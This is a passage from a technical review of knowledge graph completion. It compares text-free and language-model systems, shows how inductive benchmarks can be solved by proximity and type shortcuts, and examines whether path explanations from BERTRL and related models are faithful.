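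For ordinary link prediction, Wang and colleagues trained CoKE, a small transformer that uses no text, on single triples. In 2019 it reached a Hits@10 of 54.9% on FB15k-237 and 55.3% on WN18RR, compared with 42.0% and 52.4% for KG-BERT, a fine-tuned BERT. SimKGC and SRP-KGC have since scored far higher than CoKE on WN18RR.

Wang and colleagues also tested questions that follow a chain of up to five relations. They used two other datasets drawn from WordNet and Freebase, and varied the longest path in training:

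| Longest path in training | WordNet, Hits@10 | Freebase, Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 0.167 | 0.373 |
| 2 links | 0.495 | 0.595 |
| 3 links | 0.596 | 0.646 |
| 4 links | 0.655 | 0.712 |
| 5 links | 0.679 | 0.777 |

Models trained only on single facts were poor at chaining them. Most of the improvement came once training included two-link paths, even though the test also had longer ones. Some of this improvement may come from having more data, because the full WordNet training set has over two million paths and only about 110,000 single triples. Training on longer paths generally improved predictions of single links too.

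CoKE needs a learned vector for every entity, so it can't handle new ones. REPORT, the small transformer by Li, Wang and Mao, avoids this problem by using only relations. On unseen entities, it came close to BERTRL or beat it. But it still can't handle new relations.

### Graph models that transfer to new relations

ULTRA, MOTIF and TRIX are pre-trained graph models that can handle new entities and relations without text. ULTRA does this by building a second graph in which the nodes are relations and each link records how two relations meet. For example, "president of" and "capital of" can share a tail because both lead to a country.

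ULTRA uses one graph neural network to compute a vector for each relation from its place in the second graph, starting from the relation in the query. Another network then passes messages through the original graph, starting from the head entity, and scores every possible tail. None of ULTRA's parameters are specific to one entity or relation, so the same model works on graphs about different subjects, such as films and medicine.

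MOTIF refines this design by adding patterns that involve more than two relations. TRIX refines it by passing information back and forth between the entity and relation networks, which helps it distinguish triples that ULTRA cannot.

KRLM, the system from *Knowledge Reasoning Language Model*, combines this kind of model with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 receives a prompt that combines the text of the head and relation with vectors from an ULTRA-style network. Its layers also receive vectors for the 50 entities that the graph network scores highest. Another graph network restricts the answers to entities in the graph, and the final score averages the predictions of the language and graph parts.

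The table shows MRR on unseen entities after fine-tuning, with every entity in the graph as a candidate. Each dataset has four inductive subsets, v1 to v4.

| Dataset | ULTRA | MOTIF | TRIX | KRLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 v1 | 0.509 | 0.530 | 0.515 | 0.541 |
| FB15k-237 v4 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.493 | 0.504 |
| WN18RR v1 | 0.685 | 0.703 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| NELL-995 v1 | 0.757 | 0.712 | 0.804 | 0.682 |
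| NELL-995 v3 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.571 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 12 subsets | 0.566 | 0.582 | 0.583 | 0.590 |

KRLM has the best average, but only by 0.7 points. TRIX leads by 12 points on NELL-995 v1, and without that subset KRLM's average lead over TRIX would be about two points. KRLM has the better Hits@10 on that subset, so it often ranks the right answer near the top but not first.

KRLM averages 0.367 and TRIX averages 0.353 on 13 other datasets, which also contain new relations. Relation names should help most on these datasets, and KRLM's lead is larger, though still small.

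KRLM scores higher than all three text-free models on 20 of the 25 datasets, ties with one of them on another, and scores lower than at least one of them on the other four. In 12 of its 20 wins, the margin is less than one point. This count is a little unfair to KRLM because it compares KRLM with the best of the three models on each dataset. But it also leaves out older graph models that train on one dataset at a time. One of these, NBFNet, scores 0.741 on WN18RR v1, compared with KRLM's 0.711.

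Removing KRLM's graph encoder shows how much the model depends on graph structure. The table gives Hits@10 on four datasets, with ULTRA for comparison. The NL-0 and NL-100 datasets come from NELL.

| Dataset | KRLM | KRLM without graph encoder | ULTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 v1 | 0.705 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| WN18RR v1 | 0.801 | 0.710 | 0.793 |
| NL-0 | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.551 |
| NL-100 | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

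ULTRA, a graph model without language, beats KRLM without its graph encoder on all four datasets. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because ULTRA was pre-trained on three other graphs, while both versions of KRLM here were trained from scratch on each dataset. Removing the encoder also disables other parts of KRLM that depend on it. Even so, adding language improves on ULTRA's scores by only 0.4 to 4 points.

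KRLM also needs much more time and memory than ULTRA. For a batch of 16 queries on FB15k-237, KRLM needs 2.23 seconds and 30 GB of memory, while ULTRA needs 0.14 seconds and 2.6 GB.

A model therefore doesn't need language pre-training to use multi-hop structure, even on a graph with unfamiliar relations. But the text-free models combine information from all the paths around the head, whereas BERTRL reads one path at a time. They were also pre-trained, though on graphs instead of text.

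### Language models as path selectors

PEARL, a 2026 system by Yang and colleagues, uses a language model to choose paths and a graph network to score the candidate triple. The language model, Qwen3-4B, rates how well each path supports the triple, and the system keeps the best ones. The graph network then represents each path by learned vectors for its relations, without using their names, and adjusts those vectors to the surrounding graph.

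The adjustment matters because the same path can be stronger evidence in one context than in another. Suppose a company invests in a startup that makes a certain product. This is good evidence for an acquisition if the company holds a majority stake and the startup depends on the company's supply chain, but weak evidence if the company is a minor investor and the startup sells mainly to the company's rivals. A filter that uses only the path's relations would treat both cases alike.

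Yang and colleagues compared PEARL with CATS, which has a large language model judge the candidate itself from entity types, paths and neighbouring facts. On the first WordNet subset, CATS had an MRR of 0.194, against 0.804 for PEARL. On the first NELL subset, they were almost equal, with 0.503 for CATS and 0.508 for PEARL. CATS still put the right answer in the top ten 78% of the time on the WordNet subset, so its low MRR there may be due more to how it produces its scores than to the limits of language models.

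Other systems choose evidence without a language model. *Query Entity-Oriented Graph Neural Networks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) describes patterns by the types of entities along a path, such as person, film, company, and uses a confidence threshold to drop weakly associated patterns, much as KRST does. Like APST, it also accepts paths that never reach the candidate answer, because much of the useful evidence lies outside the direct connections between two entities.

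*Implicit Relation Linking for Question Answering over Knowledge Graph* (2026) still uses BERT to encode paths, but its task is to find the path that matches a phrase in a question, not to judge whether a missing fact is true. For example, "grandfather" could match a path that follows "father" twice. The task tests whether BERT can recognize what a chain of relations means. The system combines BERT's vector for the path's text with one from RotatE, an embedding method that treats each relation as a rotation, so a path becomes a series of rotations.

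## Can the benchmarks be solved without reading the relations?

The benchmarks can largely be solved without reading the relations. On most inductive datasets, ranking entities by how closely they connect to the query entity works surprisingly well, even though it ignores what the relations mean. Path-reading models may therefore score higher simply because a path exists, whatever relations it contains.

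### How sampling moves the wrong answers away

Teru and colleagues grew each graph outward from randomly chosen entities, capping the number added at each step, and deleted the training graph before sampling the test graph.

The deletion lengthens some connections more than others. Suppose several short routes connect Roosevelt to Washington, but only one connects him to Paris. Deleting a few entities may cut the only short route to Paris and leave Washington as close as before. Right answers usually have more routes to the query entity than wrong answers do.

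In *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang measure the effect as a distance gap, which is the average number of links from the query entity to the wrong answers minus the average number to the right ones. The gap is 4.1 links in the full WN18RR and 6.3 in its inductive versions. It is 0.46 in the full FB15k-237 and 2.42 in the inductive versions that also contain new relations.

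Changing the sampling settings didn't solve the problem. Shomer and colleagues tried 17 combinations on FB15k-237, varying the number of starting entities and the cap on neighbors. The smallest average gap was 1.14 links, still more than twice the original, and that combination left only about 7,600 training links.

### Ranking by proximity

To exploit the gap, Shomer and colleagues used Personalized PageRank, a version of the formula that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. Imagine a walker who starts at the query entity and follows links at random, in either direction. Before each step, there is a probability α that the walker jumps back to the start instead. An entity's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

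score = α Σₖ (1 − α)ᵏ Wᵏ x

Here k is the number of steps, x represents a walker starting at the query entity, and W holds the probabilities of moving from one entity to another. If α is 0.15, the factor (1 − α)ᵏ is 0.72 for two steps and 0.44 for five, so nearby entities tend to score higher. The formula needs no training and does not use the relations.

As an example, take a graph with seven links. Franklin Roosevelt was president of the USA and a cousin of Theodore Roosevelt, who worked in Washington D.C. Washington is the capital of the USA, Chicago is located in the USA, France is an ally of the USA, and Paris is the capital of France. Starting from Franklin Roosevelt with α = 0.15, the scores are:

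| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| USA | 0.253 |
| Theodore Roosevelt | 0.171 |
| Washington D.C. | 0.126 |
| France | 0.084 |
| Chicago | 0.054 |
| Paris | 0.036 |

Washington and Chicago are both two links from Franklin Roosevelt, but PageRank scores Washington higher because two routes lead to it. This order is right for the query (Franklin Roosevelt, work at, ?), though PageRank would give the same ranking for "born in" or "married to". It also ranks a country and a cousin above Washington, the correct answer. PageRank is therefore better at getting the correct answer into the top ten than at putting it first.

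The number of routes matters in real data too. In the fourth inductive subset of FB15k-237, right answers three links away have PageRank scores 328% higher than wrong answers at the same distance.

### How close PageRank comes to trained systems

The table gives Hits@10 with every entity in the test graph as a candidate. The PageRank figures come from Shomer and colleagues. The others come from *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* (Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2023), which tested the rule learner AnyBURL and the graph network NBFNet.

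| System | WN18RR v1 (%) | WN18RR, average of v1–v4 (%) | FB15k-237 v1 (%) | FB15k-237, average of v1–v4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 77.1 | 66.0 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| AnyBURL | 76.2 | 67.5 | 43.6 | 50.6 |
| NBFNet | 83.2 | 72.1 | 61.6 | 65.5 |

On the full FB15k-237, PageRank's Hits@10 is 2.7%. The smaller number of candidates in the inductive versions explains little of the jump to 42.7%, since random guessing would score about 0.9% on v1. Across 25 transductive and inductive datasets, the correlation between the distance gap and PageRank's Hits@10 is 0.87.

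Shomer and colleagues report that PageRank scores on average only 25 to 29% below the best supervised method on inductive datasets. They seem to have divided each difference by the average of the two scores. As a share of the best supervised method's score, the average shortfall over their 18 inductive datasets is about 18%, counting the one dataset where PageRank wins as a negative shortfall.

The PageRank result shows that a high Hits@10 on these datasets is weak evidence that a system uses relations. It doesn't prove that the trained systems rely on proximity. AnyBURL scores about the same as PageRank on WordNet, yet it can only reach an answer through a rule about relations. NBFNet's 23-point lead on Freebase also suggests that relations help there.

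### Datasets with a smaller gap

Shomer and colleagues built new datasets by dividing each knowledge graph into clusters with many links inside them and few between them. One cluster becomes the training graph and others become test graphs. Separating the clusters cuts few links, so distances within each cluster change little.

They tested five trained methods, including NBFNet, on the new datasets. The Hits@10 results are for test graphs with new entities but no new relations. CoDEx-M comes from Wikidata, and HetioNet is a biomedical graph.

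| Test graph | PageRank (%) | Best trained method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoDEx-M | 11.2 | 43.6 |
| WN18RR, first | 66.2 | 75.5 |
| WN18RR, second | 24.0 | 29.4 |
| HetioNet, first | 3.2 | 72.8 |
| HetioNet, second | 2.2 | 85.1 |

When four more test graphs with new relations are included, PageRank scores on average 61% below the best trained method. By Shomer and colleagues' measure, the difference is 99%. The repair works well on HetioNet but not on the first WordNet graph, where PageRank still beats three of the five trained methods. The full WN18RR has the same weakness, so a faithful sample would too.

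From the older inductive datasets to the new ones, average Hits@10 fell by 40.6% on WordNet and 9.5% on Freebase. Both averages include PageRank. Without it, the average fell by about 43% on WordNet but only 1.5% on Freebase, where three of the five trained methods improved. The old and new datasets also differ in other ways, so these changes don't isolate the effect of the shortcut. But they don't support the idea that every trained method depended on it.

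ULTRA, the pre-trained graph model, scored 69.6% and 64.5% on the two new Freebase graphs, while none of the five methods scored above 33.3% on either. Shomer and colleagues had excluded FB15k-237 from ULTRA's pre-training for this test.

### Fifty random candidates

BERTRL's test is also weak because it ranks each right answer against only 50 random wrong ones. *Are We Wasting Time?* (2024) shows that random samples generally make rankings look better than they are, and that smaller samples exaggerate more. Suppose 20 of the 1,092 wrong entities in the first Freebase test graph score above the right answer. The right answer then ranks 21st in the full list, but a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of missing all 20, which would put the right answer first.

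Most random candidates also have the wrong type. *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (2021) found that even with 500 sampled negatives, only about 10% of test facts in a large Wikidata dataset had any negative of the right type.

Ott and colleagues built a baseline that predicts only types. It learns, for example, that a place with a capital probably has a currency. Given the query "who is married to Paul?", it would propose everyone with a listed birthplace, because it doesn't use Paul's identity. Yet when correct answers were ranked against random candidates, its average Hits@10 on the four inductive Freebase datasets was 0.938, the best of 14 systems. When all entities were candidates, the average fell to 0.300.

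The baseline did worse on stricter measures and on other data. It came seventh of 14 on Freebase by MRR, and its Hits@10 on WordNet was 0.240, barely above the 0.2 expected from guessing. BERTRL's results use Hits@1 and MRR, so this problem affects them less than it affects the Hits@10 results many other systems report.

The choice of candidates can also change which system scores higher. NodePiece, a system that represents entities by the relations around them, was 17 points ahead of AnyBURL on Freebase with random candidates and 13 points behind with all candidates. Ott and colleagues released sets of 50 wrong candidates of the right type, for use with systems that are too slow to rank every entity. The set for a query about the genre of the band Oasis includes pop rock and death metal rather than countries or professions.

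PageRank ignores the relation in the query, and the type baseline ignores the entity. A system could use both the entity and the relation by choosing the nearest entity of the right type, without combining two facts by a rule. BERTRL has the information to do roughly this, because the names in its input suggest types and its path search finds nearby entities.

### Does it matter what the path says?

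BERTRL gives candidates without a path the minimum score, so its ranking depends partly on whether a path exists, regardless of the relations on it. We can infer from the design that this raises its results, but Zha and colleagues ran no experiment that isolates the effect.

A simple calculation shows how large it could be. Suppose a share q of the random wrong candidates have a path to the query entity. A baseline ranks all candidates with a path above all those without one and breaks ties at random. If the right answer has a path, the chance that it comes first is

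P = [1 − (1 − q)⁵¹] / 51q

| Wrong candidates with a path (q) | Chance that the right answer comes first |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.10 |

Guessing at random among all 51 candidates gives a Hits@1 of 0.02. If 80% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones have a path, guessing only among the candidates with a path raises that to about 0.29, without using BERT. The 5% is an invented figure, and Zha and colleagues don't report the real one. KG-BERT scores 0.341 on the Freebase subset by using names.

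BERTRL's own test still lacks this baseline as a control. The control would use the same facts, the same 50 negatives and the same limit of three links, and it would hide the test fact before searching for paths. It would take little extra computation, because BERTRL already does the search. The same control would suit ReDistLP, Iwamoto and Kaneiwa's system that combines two versions of BERTRL.

A stricter control would also include names, by having KG-BERT rank only the connected candidates. If BERTRL did no better than this control, the contents of the path would have added nothing useful.

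The PageRank results can't replace these controls. The PageRank tests use all entities as candidates and report Hits@10, whereas BERTRL's use 51 candidates and report Hits@1 and MRR. There are also no PageRank results for NELL-995, where BERTRL has its largest lead over KG-BERT. Shomer and colleagues left that dataset out because earlier work had found most of its triples too generic or meaningless.

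Even the negative examples in BERTRL's training have a path, so BERT can't learn from them the shortcut of treating any triple with a path as true. Any benefit from a path's existence comes from the minimum-score rule, which is applied outside BERT. BERT might still learn to prefer short paths.

### Rule miners can use the same paths

Comparing BERTRL with RuleN gives a good argument that the existence of a path doesn't by itself explain BERTRL's scores. RuleN has the same path limit and also can't distinguish between candidates that none of its rules reach, so if the existence of a path were enough, it should do just as well. But BERTRL leads RuleN by 13 points of Hits@1 on Freebase and 8 on NELL, though by only one on WordNet.

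The argument is weaker than it looks because RuleN can use only paths that match a learned rule, while BERTRL scores every path and so can separate more connected candidates from unconnected ones.

Anil and colleagues measured how much lower a rule learner scores because it doesn't rank the candidates its rules miss. They kept AnyBURL's ranking of the candidates it could reach and used NBFNet to rank the rest. On the first Freebase subset, with 50 negatives, Hits@10 rose from 60.4% to 84.5%. With all entities as candidates, Hits@1 rose only from 30.1% to 33.3%, so the effect may be smaller on Hits@1, the measure BERTRL reports. They give no Hits@1 results for 50 negatives, which would be the closest match to BERTRL's evaluation.

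The same doubt applies to BERTRL's large lead over RuleN with little training data. Pre-training may explain the lead, but so may a simple check for whether a path exists, which needs no training and so would work equally well with 1,000 links or 10,000.

BERTRL can also use names, which RuleN can't, so it could be beating RuleN by picking connected candidates whose names suggest the right type. Experiments that keep the paths fixed and change how the model uses them provide better evidence. Hou and colleagues did this with SRP-KGC, the system with soft paths.

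### True facts counted as wrong

Ranking all entities avoids the luck of a small sample, but it brings in more true facts that are missing from the graph, which the standard test treats as wrong answers. Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, give the example of a model asked which sports were in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The two test answers, swimming and sailing, both ranked fifth, for an MRR of 20%. The four sports above them, water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, were also at those Games. After the researchers added the missing sports they had found to the correct answers, the MRR was 82%.

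They also derived an approximation for the expected MRR when facts are missing at random:

MRR ≈ [ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577] / [β(N + 1)]

Here N is the number of true answers to a query, β is the share of them missing from the data, and ℓ is the share that the model recognizes as true. With 43 true answers and 35% of them missing, a model that recognizes 70% of the true answers has an expected MRR of about 0.19. Even a perfect model has an expected MRR of only about 0.22, because unrecorded answers take some of the top places in its ranking.

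With differences this small, chance can easily put the weaker model ahead. For the same N and β, Yang, Lin and Zhang calculate that detecting an improvement in ℓ from 0.70 to 0.75 takes at least 1,140 queries. The first inductive Freebase subset has 205 test facts. Its queries may have far fewer than 43 answers, so the number needed would differ, but small leads on it still deserve caution.

The researchers then tested the theory on an artificial family tree in which every true fact was known. When they removed some facts from the test data, some models scored lower than models that had a lower MRR on the complete data.

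The effect also appears in real data, but it is smaller. In *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025) trained four embedding models on a tenth of a large Freebase dataset. They then used the full dataset to find true answers missing from the smaller one. Excluding these answers from the ranking raised MRR by 3.9 to 7.0%, depending on the model and the version of the data. The full dataset is also incomplete, so the true effect is probably larger.

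A sample of 50 random entities will seldom include a true answer that the graph doesn't record. Candidates of the right type make the test harder, but they are also more likely to be unrecorded true answers. In the same study, the embedding models classified 77 to 95% of triples correctly when the negatives had the wrong type, but only 54 to 62% when they had the right type. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues chose each right-type negative from near the top of a model's own ranking, so some of the apparent errors may be facts missing from Freebase.

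### Text-based models on the new datasets

Shomer and colleagues did not test text-based methods, and apparently nobody has since published results for one on the repaired datasets. Newer systems are still tested on the older data. *KG-CF* (2025), which uses a large language model to filter paths, compares its method with BERTRL on samples from WN18RR, FB15k-237 and NELL-995. *MKGL* and *Knowledge Reasoning Language Model* report results on Teru and colleagues' inductive datasets, and *KGPFN* (2026) includes all twelve.

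HetioNet would be the most informative of the repaired datasets for testing a path-reading model, because PageRank does very badly on it and the best graph networks do very well. Entities in its first test graph have about 44 links on average, so most candidates probably have a path of three links or fewer, and finding one would reveal little about whether the candidate is correct. BERTRL would need a lot of computation on such a dense graph, because it runs BERT separately on every path it scores, and roughly 80,000 three-link paths start from an entity with 44 links if its neighbors have as many.

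## Does the winning path explain the prediction?

The winning path only partly explains the prediction. BERTRL's score for a fact comes from that path, but BERT may be basing the score on the names in the text rather than on the relations between them.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may trust the prediction for reasons that played no part in producing it.

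People can judge whether a path makes sense, but they can't tell by looking at it whether it caused the model's prediction. Human ratings therefore measure only plausibility.

### Paths that people find sensible

Zha and colleagues sampled 100 test facts from FB15k-237 and asked people to check BERTRL's highest-scoring path for each. The judges found that 84% of the paths made sense, though with a sample this small the true figure could be from about 76% to 90%. Zha and colleagues don't report how many judges took part, how often they agreed or what counted as making sense. They also give no baseline, and 84% would be a modest achievement if the judges would have accepted 70% of randomly chosen paths between the same entities.

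One of their examples suggests that the standard was generous. Asked for a film in which the actor Chris appears, BERTRL ranks *Jackie Brown* first with a score of 0.95. The winning path is that Chris was nominated for the same award as Robert, who acts in *Jackie Brown*. This is weak evidence, because two nominees may never have worked together, and the same relations connect Chris to every other film Robert acted in.

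The relations alone can hardly justify a score of 0.95. BERTRL trains on ten negative triples for every true one, so a kind of path justifies that score only if a true triple is 190 times as likely to have one as a negative triple is. That seems unlikely here, because the negatives come from nearby entities, which would include Robert's other films. BERT may also have used the actors' names. Zha and colleagues shortened them, but the actors are presumably Chris Tucker and Robert De Niro, who are both in the film, and BERT's pre-training text probably included the cast.

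*Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found much lower plausibility in graph-walking models such as MINERVA, using a graph drawn from Wikidata. Annotators rated paths as reasonable (1 point), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). For one model, MultiHop, more than 60% of the paths were unreasonable. MultiHop correctly predicted that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes, but its path ran through Los Angeles. Many people in the graph were born and died there, and most deaths have natural causes, so a link to the city is not evidence of how Connors died.

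The annotators also gave no points to the rule that a film's cast includes the producer's spouse, even when the conclusion was true. By that standard, the *Jackie Brown* path would probably fail too. The best path-finding model averaged 34.3 points out of 100, and the rule learner AnyBURL averaged 38.4. Always choosing the best-rated path available would have averaged only 63.4. The systems and graphs differ from those in BERTRL's study, but stricter judging probably explains part of the gap between these scores and its 84%.

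### What the maximum guarantees

BERTRL's explanation is faithful at the level of whole paths, because only the highest-scoring path sets the score. Deleting all the others changes nothing. *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) uses two measures based on deletions of this kind, each averaged over the test facts:

Fidelity− = average of |score with the explanation alone − original score|

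Fidelity+ = average of |original score − score without the explanation|

A good explanation has a low Fidelity− and a high Fidelity+. For BERTRL, Fidelity− is always zero, and Fidelity+ depends on how far the best path's score is above the next path's. In the invented scores for Roosevelt's workplace, deleting the path through the USA lowers Washington's score from 0.92 to 0.61. The winning path therefore explains why Washington scored 0.92, but Washington would have ranked first without it, because 0.61 is still higher than Chicago's 0.30.

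A ranking also depends on the other candidates. If Washington comes first mainly because most of the wrong candidates have no path, a user who sees only Washington's path can't know that.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a model described as "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other. BERTRL's design shows which path produced the prediction, but BERT processes that path together with the question and both entity names, and the score doesn't show which of those words affected it.

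### Which words in the path mattered?

Researchers could find out by changing one part of the winning path at a time. For the Roosevelt example, the results should differ depending on what BERT uses:

| Change | If BERT uses the relations | If BERT uses the names |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a relation ("president of" becomes "born in") | Score falls | Score barely changes |
| Reverse a link ("USA president of Franklin Roosevelt") | Score falls | Score barely changes |
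| Rename the entities throughout | Score barely changes | Score falls |

The altered path should be scored on its own, since otherwise another path could become the maximum and hide the change. The test also needs a control, because strange wording alone may lower a score. One control is to replace "president of" with "head of state of", which should leave the score about the same.

Reversing a link is a useful test because the evidence on BERT's sensitivity to word order is mixed. In *Out of Order* (2020), Pham, Bui and colleagues shuffled the input words of BERT-based classifiers on several language tasks, and 75 to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested whether BERT could predict a verb from who did what to whom, as in a sentence about a customer and a waitress. Replacing either noun with a generic word had relatively little effect on BERT-base's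 accuracy.

However, *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) found that BERT's layers clearly distinguish the onion in "The chef chopped the onion" from the onion in "The onion chopped the chef". BERT can evidently represent the direction of a relation, but a fine-tuned model may still not use that direction if the names alone are enough to get most training examples right.

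Another option is deletion. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes single entities, links or sections from a path in a language model's input to find which ones most influence its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests usually assume that each part contributes independently, which is false for a two-hop inference. If BERT combines the two Roosevelt triples, removing either one destroys the inference, so each appears fully responsible for it. That pattern would still be informative, because if removing "Washington D.C. capital of USA" lowered the score and removing the other triple did not, BERT would probably be relying on one triple instead of combining two.

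Zha and colleagues report none of these tests for BERTRL.

### KRST's grouped explanations

KRST, the sentence-transformer system by Su and colleagues, gives several explanations for each fact. It already has a vector for every path, so a clustering algorithm can group similar paths. For the fact that the film *Atlantic City* is a drama, one group contains a path through Netflix (average score 1.0), another contains paths through similar films (0.837), and a third contains paths through awards (0.593).

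Su and colleagues rescale these scores so that the best path gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A score of 1.0 therefore means only that a path scored highest for that fact, even if all the paths were poor. The groups also make the prediction seem to rest on more paths than it does. Like BERTRL, KRST uses only the highest path score, so the paths through similar films and awards add nothing to the prediction's score.

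The top path isn't always sensible either. These are some of KRST's paths for the fact that the actor Kelsey Grammer speaks English:

| Path | Scaled score |
|---|---|
| Grammer shares a religion, Catholicism, with Brittany Snow, who has dubbed a performance in English | 1.000 |
| Grammer and Tim Curry were nominated for the same award, and Curry speaks English | 0.780 |
| Grammer shares a nomination with Jay Kogen, who is linked to *The Simpsons*, a program in English | 0.774 |

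Catholics speak many languages, so a shared religion is poor evidence that two people speak the same one. A shared nomination for a Tony Award, an American theater prize, is better evidence. The religion path is still a faithful explanation, because it set KRST's score, but it isn't a plausible one. Shared words don't obviously explain why the religion path won, because the path through Tim Curry contains the exact relation in question, "person language".

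KRST does better on the fact that California contains Carlsbad. In its top path, California contains San Diego County, which contains Carlsbad. This is close to a deduction, because a place inside a county is also inside the county's state. The next-best path, which scores 0.801, connects California and Carlsbad by little more than the fact that weddings take place in both. Su and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and report no human study of how often the top path is sensible.

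### Changing every link in the graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested faithfulness on a larger scale in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained question-answering models with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. They then froze the models and altered every link in the graph. If the models relied on meaningful paths, their accuracy should have dropped.

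Simple alterations included swapping relations between links, attaching links to different entities, and deleting all but ten links. Raman and colleagues also trained a program to replace relations with unlikely ones while keeping the models' accuracy high. The table shows the accuracy of two models, RN and MHGRN, on two sets of questions.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA, RN (%) | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN (%) | OpenBookQA, RN (%) | OpenBookQA, MHGRN (%) |
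|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Links attached to other entities | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by the trained program | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |

On OpenBookQA, RN was as accurate with ten links as with the whole graph. Even when Raman and colleagues replaced the graph's vector with zeros, both models kept more than half of their advantage over the version without a graph. Most of that advantage must come from something other than the facts available at test time, perhaps a difference in training.

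On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the simple alterations removed the graph's entire benefit, so the models did depend on its contents. The trained program preserved about half of the benefit, but it was searching for alterations that would keep accuracy high, so its success shows only that some nonsensical graphs can help.

The same study found that two film recommendation systems scored exactly the same after the relations were swapped, but did much worse when nearly all the links were deleted. Their scores depended on which items were linked, but not on how the links were labelled.

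Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate MHGRN's top paths for questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average relevance rating was 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA. The raters agreed only slightly, and they rated paths for the wrong answer choices too, which are probably less relevant.

These results don't apply directly to BERTRL. RN and MHGRN use BERT for the question and answer, and a separate network for the graph. A final layer combines the two, so the model can answer from the text alone. BERTRL gives BERT the path and the candidate fact together, and a candidate without a path gets the minimum score. Deleting the graph would therefore ruin BERTRL's ranking by giving every candidate the minimum score, but swapping the graph's relations might not ruin it if BERT relies on the entity names.

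### Newer models with altered evidence

In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep each question the same but change its graph. One question asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The original graph connects Paris to France and France to the euro. One altered graph lacks a necessary link, so the right answer is "insufficient information". Another replaces the euro with the French franc, so a model that follows the graph should answer "French franc".

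A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters correctly chose "insufficient information" for 55% of the questions when the graph lacked a link needed to answer them. Many of its other responses may have come from memory, or from relevant facts in the graph that didn't establish the answer. Adding a component that checks whether the graph contains enough evidence raised the figure to 68%.

*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tested how much an AI agent's accuracy depended on the entities it cited after exploring a graph. Removing those entities cut accuracy from 76% to 36% on 25 questions, while removing the same number of other entities did not lower it. The citations were therefore important but incomplete. With only the cited entities left in the graph, accuracy was 68%, and it fell to 28% and 24% for two versions of the agent with stricter citation rules. BERTRL's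 winning path is more complete in this respect, because it always reproduces the original score by itself.

### Checking the path as well as the answer

*HiddenPathQA* (Jo and Choi, 2026) is a benchmark that scores the path a system retrieves as well as its final answer. Its 1,055 multiple-choice questions require two to six hops and don't name the relations involved. For example, answering "Which condition could Andrew have due to family history?" requires following "father" twice to reach Andrew's grandfather, then finding the grandfather's medical condition and checking that it is hereditary.

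A second version of the benchmark replaces the names of people, drugs and other specific entities with meaningless codes, but keeps relations and types such as "disease". The table gives results for GPT-5-mini. Path F1 measures the overlap between the relations a system retrieved and those on the correct path.

| Method | Accuracy, real names (%) | Accuracy, invented names (%) | Path F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
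| No graph, with written reasoning | 69.1 | 23.1 | – |
| KAPING, which retrieves triples similar to the question | 70.1 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| R2-KG, which explores one hop at a time | 66.6 | 40.9 | 45.8 |
| TieredHolistic, which compares whole chains of relations | 82.5 | 59.6 | 69.6 |
| Correct path supplied | 97.9 | 90.1 | – |

With real names, KAPING does barely better than the model without a graph. On the questions KAPING answers correctly, its path F1 is only 45.5%, so it often reaches the right answer without the right path. With invented names, the model without a graph does no better than always choosing option b, which would score 26%.

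Path F1 still measures plausibility, because it compares a path with one that people approved. A system could retrieve the right path and then answer from memory. The invented names make that much harder, so accuracy on them is better evidence that a system uses the graph.

When given the correct path, GPT-5-mini used it well, even with invented names and very little reasoning before each answer. Finding the path was harder. Jo and Choi also rewrote questions from two older benchmarks to hide their relations. A variant of their method that considers chains of every length at once scored between 93% and 98% on the rewritten questions with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

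## Can BERT combine facts stored in its weights?

In the most direct test, BERT learned several one-step rules but almost never combined two stored facts. Larger and newer models can sometimes do it, though they are much better at combining facts given in the prompt.

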